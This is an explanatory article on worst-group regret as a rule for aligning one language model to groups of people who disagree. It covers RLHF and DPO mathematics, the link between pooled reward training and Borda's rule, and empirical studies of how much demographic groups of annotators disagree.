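# Worst-group regret as a rule for aligning AI models to people who disagree

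## What is worst-group regret?

Worst-group regret is a way of scoring an AI model whose users want different things. A group's regret is the benefit it would get from the model best suited to it alone, minus the benefit it gets from the model actually in use. The worst-group regret is the largest of these regrets, and the matching training rule is to pick the model that makes it as small as possible. This rule is one of several proposals for combining conflicting human judgments in a single language model.

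### How comparisons train a model

A language model starts out as a program that predicts the next piece of text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through several later stages of training, called post-training. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the standard method comes from OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the developers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. They then collected human comparisons between answers to about 33,000 prompts and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they used about 31,000 prompts to adjust the first model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

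RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Developers teach mathematics and coding largely by rewarding answers that a program can check. They still rely mostly on human preferences to teach style, tone and other qualities that have no answer key, and reasonable people disagree about these qualities. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the other one shown.

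The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, the reward r(x, y). To connect such numbers with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

Pr(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, people prefer each one half the time. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, people prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

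The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the trained model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*. So we can learn from comparisons how much better one response is than another for a person, but not how well off that person is overall.

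The last stage needs a little notation. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Seen this way, as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, the model is a policy. Let π₀ be the policy before this stage. The developer looks for the π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy could wander off to strange text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The best policy has an exact form:

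π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the smaller β is, the faster the factor grows.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can run this formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

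The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences in reward. The formula then gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy. A developer can therefore adjust the policy directly until the recorded choices become probable, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method is called direct preference optimization, or DPO. It has the same optimum as the older procedure, and anyone who has π* and π₀ can still compute the reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

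### Why a single model needs an aggregation rule

These formulas don't record who made each comparison. Suppose that 75 of every 100 annotators (the people who judge the answers) firmly prefer response y₁ and the other 25 just as firmly prefer y₂. The reward model learns a reward gap of ln 3, about 1.1, because that gap predicts a 75% chance of choosing y₁. It would learn the same gap if all 100 annotators mildly preferred y₁ and each picked it three times out of four. The pooled data therefore can't distinguish a divided population from an unsure one. Optimisation then favours y₁ more strongly the smaller β is. If the starting policy gives both responses equally often and β is 1, the trained policy gives y₂ a quarter of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds against y₂ are 3¹⁰ to 1, so the 25 annotators who prefer it will see it about once in 59,000 answers.

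*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward to their pooled labels is a way of combining preferences, not just estimation. This answers the usual defence of pooling, which treats conflicting labels as noisy readings of one shared truth. With unlimited comparisons, and a reward free to take any value for each response, Bradley–Terry training ranks the responses to a prompt by their Borda scores. The Borda score of a response is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative, and ranking by it is a voting rule from the eighteenth century. A developer who trains this way has roughly adopted Borda's rule, even without having thought about aggregation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that if the labels come from an unrepresentative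 group of contractors, the result reflects that rule applied to those contractors and differs from the preferences of society.

A single policy that treats all users alike has one distribution over responses to each prompt, and any such distribution gives some people more of what they want than others. A developer who uses such a policy therefore can't avoid choosing whom to favour, but can make the choice openly by estimating a separate reward for each group and then stating how to combine them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates these two steps and compares three ways of combining the rewards: their average, the reward of the worst-off party, and Nash welfare, which is the product of the parties' utilities. The statistical error shrinks at the same rate under all three, so learnability gives little reason to favour one over another, and the case for any of them has to be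 made on other grounds.

### Regret, and the rule that minimises it

Divide the population into groups, numbered k = 1 to K. Let Uₖ(π) be the average utility that group k gets from policy π, where utility is a number for how good a response is for the group. ("Reward" is the name for such a number when a developer has learned it from data.) Among all the feasible policies, let πₖ be the one that is best for group k alone. The utility Uₖ(πₖ) is the group's ceiling. The regret of group k under π is the distance from the ceiling:

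Rₖ(π) = Uₖ(πₖ) − Uₖ(π)

The minimax regret rule is then: choose the policy π for which the largest of R₁(π), …, R_K(π) is smallest.

A group's ceiling is the most it could get from any feasible policy, meaning one within the developer's reach. A group that no available model can help therefore has a low ceiling and little regret, however badly off it is.

A small example has one prompt, five possible responses and three groups. Group A makes up 70% of the people, B 20% and C 10%. For now, we consider only policies that always give the same response.

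| Response | Utility for A | Utility for B | Utility for C | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | **3** |
| R | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| T | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 9 | 4 | | | | |

Group A does best with P, B with T and C with S, so the ceilings are 10, 9 and 4. Under Q, group A falls short by 10 − 7 = 3, B by 9 − 7 = 2 and C by 4 − 2 = 2. The largest of these is 3. Every other response leaves some group at least 4 short, and so Q wins, although it is nobody's favourite. (Averaging over people would select P, and maximising the lowest utility would select S.)

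The sizes of the groups did not affect this result. If A were 98% of the population and the others 1% each, the answer would still be Q. How much each group has at stake does matter. Group C's utilities run only from 1 to 4, so its regret can never exceed 3, and deleting C from the table would not change the outcome. The rule protects groups with a lot to lose, whatever their size, rather than small groups as such.

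Policies may also randomise, which here does slightly better than always giving Q. A policy that gives Q seven times in eight and P the rest of the time gives A and B a regret of 2.625 each and C a regret of 2.125. No other mixture of the five responses makes the largest regret smaller. The rule can therefore favour a model whose answers vary, even when everyone's preferences are fixed and known.

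### Where the proposal came from

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, proposed the rule for language models. They worried that RLHF and DPO cater to the majority of annotators. They assumed that annotators fall into a few unlabelled types, trained a separate policy for each type, and then combined these into one policy with the smallest worst-case regret. DPO let them recover rewards from policies, so they could compute the regrets without fitting a reward model.

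Chidambaram and colleagues choose regret partly because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators' comparisons do not determine the level of a group's rewards. The max-min rule, which raises the lowest reward, depends on how these levels compare across groups. Adding 100 to every reward of one group may therefore change the max-min choice, even though no annotator would have answered any question differently. In a regret, the extra 100 appears in both terms and cancels. Chidambaram and colleagues grant that setting each group's lowest reward to zero could repair max-min, but they still prefer regret because a group with low rewards may care very little which response it gets.

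The cancellation removes a constant added to a group's utilities, but not a factor that multiplies them. If all of C's utilities in the table are multiplied by five, C's regrets under Q and R become 10 and 5, and the rule selects R. Minimax regret therefore needs units that mean the same thing for every group. The Bradley–Terry model supplies a kind of unit, since a lead of 1 always corresponds to the same odds, but those odds also depend on how consistently people answer. The model would therefore put the rewards of a careful group and a careless group on different scales, even if their feelings were equally strong.

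Chidambaram and colleagues treat negative regret as zero. Regret can be negative in their setup because each group's benchmark is the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and another policy, further from the starting model, may give the group more raw reward. A group that does better than its benchmark therefore does not affect which group's regret is largest.

The proposal has changed since 2024. The peer-reviewed version, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026), keeps the regret criterion. It also shows that rankings of three or more responses can reveal the hidden user types, but choices between two responses cannot if each user makes only a few, even with infinitely many users.

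### Other things called minimax regret

The phrase is older than language models, and a reader who looks it up will mostly find the original rule, which is for one person who must act without knowing the state of the world. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951. The person works out how much worse each act does than the best act in each possible state, then picks the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. The arithmetic is the same as in the table. If A, B and C were three states of the world instead of three groups, a person following Savage's rule would choose Q.

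The columns here are groups, whereas Savage's are states of the world. Only one state is actual, so Savage's chooser will suffer only one of the three regrets under Q. The groups all exist, so all three regrets occur at once, to different people. Savage's rule is also meant for cases in which the chooser has no probabilities. A developer usually knows, at least roughly, that A is 70% of the population, so leaving out the group sizes is a moral decision that can't be justified by ignorance. An argument for minimax regret under uncertainty therefore needs further support before it applies to groups.

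The second use is in preference elicitation, the study of how to learn what one person wants by asking questions. For example, in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used about 40 pairwise questions to learn how each participant weighed goals such as equity and deaths on the waiting list. A system must often make a recommendation while many utility functions still fit the answers. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes the minimax regret approach. For each option x, the system finds the largest value of u(x′) − u(x) over all rival options x′ and all utility functions u that remain possible. It then recommends the option with the lowest such value. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) uses the same criterion to select the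 questions as well, which is computationally hard in general when the options are discrete.

In elicitation, the maximum regret is taken over guesses about one person. Further answers rule out guesses, and with enough answers the regret can fall to zero. More answers don't remove conflict between groups. The utilities in the table are known exactly, yet the best lottery still leaves two groups with a regret of 2.625.

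Regret has a different meaning in online learning, where a learner makes a choice in each of T rounds. Its cumulative regret is the total reward of the best fixed choice in hindsight minus the total reward it earned. "Minimax regret" there is the smallest cumulative regret that any learning method can guarantee on the hardest problem of a given kind. It is used to evaluate learning methods and doesn't involve groups of people. Chidambaram and colleagues use both senses of regret, since they find their policy with low worst-group regret by running Hedge, an online learning algorithm with guarantees on cumulative regret.

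*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) defines regret in yet another way, as how far a response falls short of the best decision in the same context. It treats a person's preference for one response over another as a sign that the preferred response has less regret. This is a theory of what a single comparison expresses, and it offers no way to settle a disagreement between two people who choose differently between the same responses.

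## How much do groups of annotators disagree?

The example with groups A, B and C assumed conflicting utilities. Whether the rule matters in practice depends on how often and how strongly real groups disagree about which responses they want. If they mostly want the same ones, a single model can bring every group close to its ceiling, leaving little regret to minimise.

### Training on one group's ratings

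For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and scored each response from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. A model without safety filtering had written the 1,761 responses, so raters saw some that a commercial chatbot would not give. People who rated the same response gave it different scores in 85% of cases, counting any difference, even between a 3 and a 4.

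Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. The longer version, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), shows that these percentages are odds ratios from a regression that allows for each rater's general severity, not distances on the rating scale. The last column below converts them into chances.

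| Rating | Comparison | Odds ratio | First group's chance of agreeing, if the second group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Men and women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypically biased | Men and women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Sensitive | Conservatives and liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sensitive | Black and White participants | 1.58 | 61% |
| Emotionally aware | Conservatives and liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotionally aware | Black and White participants | 1.44 | 59% |
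| Helpful | Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

The regressions tested 70 differences, and only these seven were significant. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models on one group's ratings at a time, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised that score by 0.083. Relative to these effects, the choice of raters made a small difference to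 toxicity and a considerable one to emotional awareness.

For toxicity, how disagreement was handled mattered more than who the raters were. Keeping every rating gave a reduction of 0.242, while taking a majority vote on each response gave 0.158. Averaging the ratings also leaves one label per response but gave 0.229, so keeping every rating can't have beaten majority voting only because it provided more training examples.

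These results don't measure regret. To estimate women's regret under the model trained on men's ratings, researchers would have to ask women to rate both that model and the one trained on women's ratings. A toxicity score from an outside judge doesn't show which model either group would prefer. It is also puzzling that Black and conservative participants gave the higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Two groups may want the same thing from a model even if one gives higher ratings than the other.

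### Which disagreements produce regret

It helps to split a rating into parts. Suppose person i, who belongs to group k, rates response y:

rating = quality(y) + level(k) + taste(k, y) + level(i) + taste(i, y) + noise

Here quality(y) is the part of the response's appeal that everyone agrees on. The two levels describe how high the group, and the person within it, rates responses in general. taste(k, y) is how much the group particularly likes this response, taste(i, y) is how the person's liking for it differs from the group's, and noise is whatever would change if the person rated the same response again.

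Only taste(k, y) can produce regret between groups. If it is zero for every group and response, all groups have the same best policy, and one model can give each group its ceiling. level(k) adds the same amount to group k's utility for every response, so it cancels out of the regret. The differences in the table above are differences in level(k). They show that one group rates the whole pool of responses higher or lower than another, but the two groups might still pick the same responses from it. Personal tastes also cancel out, because a group's utility is an average over its members. A group split evenly between two responses therefore looks indifferent, however strongly its members feel.

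### Choosing between answers

Comparisons measure taste more directly than ratings do, because a person who must pick one of several responses can't be generous to all of them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed such choices in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, using nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four responses to each. The researchers had prepared three of the responses, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced between them. Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, traditional versus secular values and economic and physical security versus self-expression. For example, one response to a user who has suffered a loss might offer the comfort of faith, and another might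 mention that healing takes time.

In all five countries, most people's average position was near the balanced one, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values. So if each country counted as a group, much of the disagreement would be within groups. Language models varied far less. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 of them the same prompts, and the English responses were almost all secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41% of participants had average positions within the range the models covered.

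This uniformity can hide disagreement from developers who collect preference data. They usually draw the candidate responses from a model at random, and a set of four drawn this way contained a traditional response only 15% of the time. Annotators who would prefer a traditional response cannot choose it when it is missing, so a developer will estimate a regret of zero where the true regret is large. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a 2024 dataset from Kirk and colleagues with 1,500 annotators and 27,172 comparisons. They relabelled it as if every annotator consistently favoured one of the four values, but models fine-tuned on the original responses still barely moved towards that value. When the candidates instead came from a model instructed to represent diverse values, fine-tuned models beat their starting versions in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used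 this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries.

This research grew out of PRISM and three other datasets. In DICES (2023), Aroyo and colleagues had many people judge the safety of the same chatbot conversations. OpinionQA (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) and GlobalOpinionQA (Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compare language models' answers with those of survey respondents. OpinionQA does this across American demographic groups, and GlobalOpinionQA does it across countries. Surveys show that groups hold different opinions, but people who disagree about abortion may still want the same kind of answer when they ask a chatbot about it.

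*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two anonymous models at once, on a topic of their choice, and picked the better one. Preferences differed most by age. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55, while in Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

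Ranks exaggerate disagreement, though, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a trivial difference in appeal can move a model several places. The regret of older British users under Magistral depends on how much more they like their favourite model than Magistral, and that gap could be very small even with Magistral in tenth place.

### Between groups and within them

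*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) provides fairly direct evidence of how much of this variation follows group lines. In the study, 637 people rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, and each image received about 32 ratings. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest ethnic gap was between Black and White raters, at 0.57. The figure for the youngest and oldest generations was 0.503.

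One can turn such gaps into rough shares of variance. Let d be the distance between the averages of two equally large groups, in units of the standard deviation within a group. The share of variance that lies between the groups is then

(d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

If scores follow a bell curve, a probability of 0.57 corresponds to a d of about 0.25, or 1.5% of the variance. The gap between women and men accounts for 0.8%. The same calculation for the largest odds ratio in Ali and colleagues' regressions (helpfulness, ages 51–60) gives at most about 2%. On these figures, about 98% of the variation comes from the responses themselves, individual differences and noise. However, these percentages reflect only how high or low a group rates overall, which cancels out when regret is calculated.

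Rastogi and colleagues tested for shared taste by dividing the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders. A ratio of 1 means the group has no common view of its own. The ratio was 0.98 for men, 1.04 for women, 1.06 for White raters and 1.12 for Black raters. It rose for narrower groups, to 1.30 for Black millennials and 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z. Only the ratios for these two groups and for Black raters as a whole remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Even in the group with the highest ratio, members agree only loosely. Agreement among all raters was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity, and 1.39 times that is 0.33.

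Agreement within groups is similarly weak for text ratings. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement on toxicity was 0.38 for both women and men, 0.39 for liberals and 0.33 for conservatives. A figure of 0.38 means that two women rating the same response disagreed 62% as much as they would if the ratings were shuffled among the responses. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) also shows how little we can learn about a group from one member. A language model's single guess at a gender group's average toxicity rating was about as accurate as the average of three to five people's own ratings.

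*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyses four English datasets on harmful language. Unlike many earlier analyses, its regressions give each annotator a personal baseline, which matters because each person contributes many ratings. In the POPQUORN dataset, 262 people gave 13,036 ratings, about 50 each. If a regression treats these ratings as independent, the habits of a few severe individuals will look like a trait of their group.

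| Dataset | Raters | Items | Ratings | Rater traits with a reliable effect of their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | 262 | 1,500 | 13,036 | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | 3,556 | 17,693 | None |
| D3CODE (toxicity) | 4,309 | 4,402 | 139,379 | Moral concern for protecting others from harm |
| CTDP (offensiveness) | 10,958 | 97,489 | 221,087 | Views about the particular comment |

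No demographic trait had a reliable effect by itself in POPQUORN or Measuring Hate Speech, although an earlier analysis of POPQUORN, without personal baselines, had found some. For CTDP, Maurer and colleagues could fit their model only to three subsets, about 16% of the data. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so "none" in the table means that no effect was large and certain enough to remain. Most of the effects that remained came from particular wording, or from a trait combined with wording or with another trait. They conclude that individual reactions to particular items explain more of the variation than demographic traits do.

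If group membership mattered much, knowing it should also help to predict a person's ratings. Maurer and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed, with gains in some studies and no convincing gain in others. Rastogi and colleagues report a large gain, but it is probably weak evidence that demographics matter. They asked a small language model to rate the images as members of each group would, and the rank correlation with the group's real ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23 when the prompt described the group. But people agree to some extent about which images are harmful, so even a predictor that ignores groups should do better than 0.02. The baseline probably failed for some reason other than the missing group description.

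These results suggest that worst-group regret computed over age, sex and ethnicity is unlikely to be large. This doesn't mean that people want the same things, because most of the conflict seems to lie within demographic groups, where the rule can't measure it. Groups inferred from people's choices might capture more of it.

### Where the gaps are large

Averages over many items can hide a few on which groups disagree sharply. Rastogi and colleagues looked for these by simulating safety panels of five raters and counting the images that a panel from one group would usually call unsafe and a panel of everyone else would call safe. Of the 450 images that concerned bias or stereotypes, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that the others passed, or roughly one in eighteen. Age made no large difference for violent or sexually explicit images. The researchers had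 sought out images that divided trained safety raters, so the proportion of images that divide groups should be lower in ordinary use.

Wording also affects some groups' ratings more than others'. In D3CODE, Maurer and colleagues found signs that women rate comments as more toxic when they contain slurs about prostitution. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In Measuring Hate Speech, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. An analysis of age alone would average out these opposite effects. Petrova and colleagues' model of chatbot preferences adds up separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it also can't represent a preference specific to, say, older conservatives.

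Some gaps nearly disappear in everyday conversation. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked which was better overall. Ethics rarely came up, because about 70% of the conversations were requests for information, which seldom give a model the chance to behave unethically. The high tie rate is therefore not evidence that people agree about ethics.

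### How measurement creates false regret

Suppose five responses are equally good for everyone, so every true regret is zero. A developer estimates a group's utility for each response from n ratings with a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate has a standard error of 1/√n. The group's estimated ceiling is the highest of the five estimates, which is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value. A response chosen before seeing the ratings will therefore appear, on average, to have a regret of 1.16/√n, which is 0.12 with 100 ratings per response and 0.58 with four. The group with the fewest ratings will usually appear to have the largest regret, and minimax regret will then fit the model to noise in that group's ratings. Averaging is less affected because it gives a small group little weight.

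Samples this small are common. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures disagreement by how often the majorities of two groups prefer opposite models. In the HUMAINE votes it analyses, one ethnic group supplied only 1,392 votes on 15 models, or about 13 for each of the 105 possible pairs. If 55% of that group prefer one model to another, the majority in a sample of 13 votes will favour the other one 36% of the time.

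Noise also makes individuals seem more varied than they are. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, each participant's position on a value dimension was an average over about seven prompts. If a person chose among the three prepared responses at random, that average would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would often fall well away from the middle. Some of the spread within countries must therefore be due to chance.

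The cleanest way to separate noise from taste is to ask the same person the same question twice, but studies of this kind rarely do. A weaker check is whether an effect appears again with different people. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the D3CODE annotators into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each separately. Only about half of the reliable effects appeared in both.

Differences in how groups use rating scales cause a different problem. Suppose group A prefers response X and group B prefers Y, and both feel equally strongly. A's members rate their favourite 5 and the other response 1, while B's members give a 4 and a 2. If the policy gives X with probability p, the regrets calculated from these ratings are 4(1 − p) for A and 2p for B. Minimizing the larger regret gives p = 2/3, so A gets its way twice as often as B only because its members use more of the scale.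 With true utilities, each group would get its way half the time.

If one group gives higher ratings overall, this does no harm as long as the developer only compares responses with each other, but it can cause problems when the developer uses a cut-off. If a model must refuse whenever predicted harm exceeds 3, a group that gives higher numbers for the same feeling will seem to want more refusals. The wording of the question also changes the gaps between groups. Rastogi and colleagues found a gap of 0.57 between Black and White raters when they asked how harmful the rater found an image, and 0.53 when they asked how harmful other people would find it.

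Comparisons don't require numerical scales, but some people still declare ties more readily than others. In Petrova and colleagues' comparisons, people over 55 declared an overall tie 12.5% of the time, against 9.7% for those under 35. On task performance, the figures were 39% and 32%. Their statistical model uses the same tie parameter for all ages on each question, so it may count the extra ties as weaker preferences and make older users' regret look smaller. Older users may declare more ties because they care less about the difference, in which case their regret should be lower, or because they find the difference harder to see, in which case it should not.

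The last source of false regret is that different groups often judge different things. HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics. If younger people mostly ask about programming and older people about health, and model M is better at programming while model N is better at health, the two age groups will rank the models in opposite orders, even if everybody would agree on the better answer to any given question. Someone who must choose between M and N faces real regret, but it comes from the models' different skills, not from a conflict of values. Someone who trains a model can remove this regret entirely, because a single policy can answer programming questions as M does and health questions as N does.

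Collected data can produce the same illusion by accident. In Measuring Hate Speech, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators seemed less inclined to call a text hateful when it contained many slang words, misspellings or non-Latin characters. They then found that Hindu annotators had happened to receive more of these texts and mostly rated them as not hateful. Researchers can't rule out such effects in PRISM, because it has only one annotator per prompt. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, so researchers can compare groups on the same prompt and candidate responses.

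## What happens to minorities when preferences are pooled?

A developer who fits one reward model or policy to everyone's comparisons never sees how the groups' preferences differ. A minority's regret under this pooled training depends on what the fitting computes.

### What pooled training computes

Suppose group k supplies a share wₖ of the comparisons, and its members choose response y₁ over y₂ with probability pₖ. In the pooled data, y₁ then wins with probability

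p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that predicting a mixture of the groups' preferences minimises the usual training loss. Each group is weighted by its share of the comparisons, not its share of the users, so a group that makes up 20% of users but supplies 5% of the comparisons gets a weight of 5%.

With two groups, the pooled probability differs from each group's probability by the gap between the two groups' probabilities times the other group's share of the comparisons. If group A supplies 80% of the comparisons and chooses y₁ 90% of the time, while group B supplies 20% and chooses it 10% of the time, the pooled figure is 74%, which is 16 points below A's rate and 64 points above B's.

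With three or more responses, a single reward for each may not reproduce every mixture of preferences. If three equally large groups rank the responses, from best to worst, as y₁ y₂ y₃, y₂ y₃ y₁ and y₃ y₁ y₂, then two thirds of people prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, so training gives all three responses equal rewards that predict an even split on every pair.

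The fitted rewards do match each response's average result. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each reward is zero, and Halpern and colleagues show that this amounts to

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

where z is a randomly drawn candidate response. The right-hand side rises with r(y), which is why training ranks responses by their Borda scores. The result is older than language models, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated it for RLHF. If the developer samples candidates evenly, this is the ordinary Borda count. Otherwise, rivals that come up often weigh more, and a different choice of candidates can produce a different winner without anyone changing their mind.

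Some developers first reduce the labels on each pair of responses to a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. If 25 of every 100 people dissent, their labels still lower the winner's reward under Borda's rule, but have no effect on it once each pair is reduced to a majority vote.

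### When a mild majority outvotes an intense minority

Pooling counts people's choices, which show little about how much they care. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users value response y₁ at 1 more than y₂, and the other 30% value y₂ at M more than y₁. The table follows this example through training, with a starting policy that gives both responses equally often and a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

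| M | Average utility of y₁ minus that of y₂ | Pooled chance of choosing y₁ | Share of y₁ after training | Minority's regret after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59% | 98% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 55% | 87% | 1.74 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 53% | 74% | 2.22 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51% | 62% | 6.16 |

When M exceeds 7/3, y₂ has the higher average utility, but pooled training still favours y₁, however large M is. The majority is 70% of the population and chooses y₁ 73% of the time, so its y₁ choices alone make up more than half of all choices. A majority with a preference this mild always wins if it is larger than about 68% of the population. A smaller majority can lose. With a 60–40 split and M = 3, for example, y₁ wins only 46% of comparisons.

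The strength of a person's preference counts, but only up to a point. A utility gap of 1 raises the person's chance of choosing the better response 23 percentage points above one half, a gap of 2 raises it 38 points, and a gap of 5 raises it 49, close to the maximum of 50. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same point by writing both average utility and the Borda score as averages over people. Average utility uses each person's utility as it is, while the Borda score first converts it into roughly the share of alternatives that the person likes less, which flattens out at both extremes. In their example, the pooled data gave too little weight to a minority of low-income students who cared a lot about hearing of Pell Grants, American government grants for students in financial need.

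Aouad and colleagues derive the discount in another way. They describe each person by a vector of weights on the features of a response, and assume that the feature differences between compared responses follow a bell curve. The pooled estimate then points in the same direction as a weighted average of these vectors, with more weight on people whose answers are harder to predict. They also say that the limit ignores people with extremely strong preferences, which seems overstated. As a person's preferences get stronger, their weight falls towards zero, but the vector it multiplies grows just as fast, so their total influence levels off at a maximum.

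In the last row of the table, always giving y₂ would raise average utility and cut the largest regret from 6.16 to 1. Even a developer who cared only about average utility would therefore have reason to object to pooling, so examples like this one can't by themselves show that worst-group regret is a better goal than average utility.

### A lower bound on a group's shortfall

Chakraborty and colleagues also ask how badly pooling must serve a distinctive group. What they call a group's alignment gap is its regret under the pooled policy, with the KL penalty counted as part of utility. Their theorem has the form

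regret of group k ≥ C · ε(1 − wₖ)/β²

where C depends on the features from which the model computes rewards. The number ε measures distinctiveness. To find it, pick a reference group j, and take the distance between the choice probabilities of k and j. Then subtract the largest distance between j and any group other than k. The theorem applies if the result is positive.

The proof has three steps. First, the mixture formula and the triangle inequality imply that the pooled choice probabilities differ from the group's own by at least ε(1 − wₖ). Second, because the logistic function has bounded slope, the pooled reward must also differ from the group's reward. Third, a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward loses at least an amount proportional to the square of the distance between the two rewards. These steps seem to give a bound with the square of ε(1 − wₖ), but the theorem has ε(1 −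 wₖ) without the square. Both versions grow as a group becomes more distinctive or supplies fewer comparisons.

Group size has a limited effect on the bound in this formula. The factor 1 − wₖ is 0.5 for a group with half of the comparisons and 0.99 for a group with 1%, so shrinking a group from half the data to almost nothing only roughly doubles the bound. Distinctiveness can vary much more, and it also depends on how the developer draws the groups. If a minority is split into two groups with identical preferences, both are equally far from everyone else, so ε is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing for either. Merging the two groups restores the bound, even though nobody's situation has changed.

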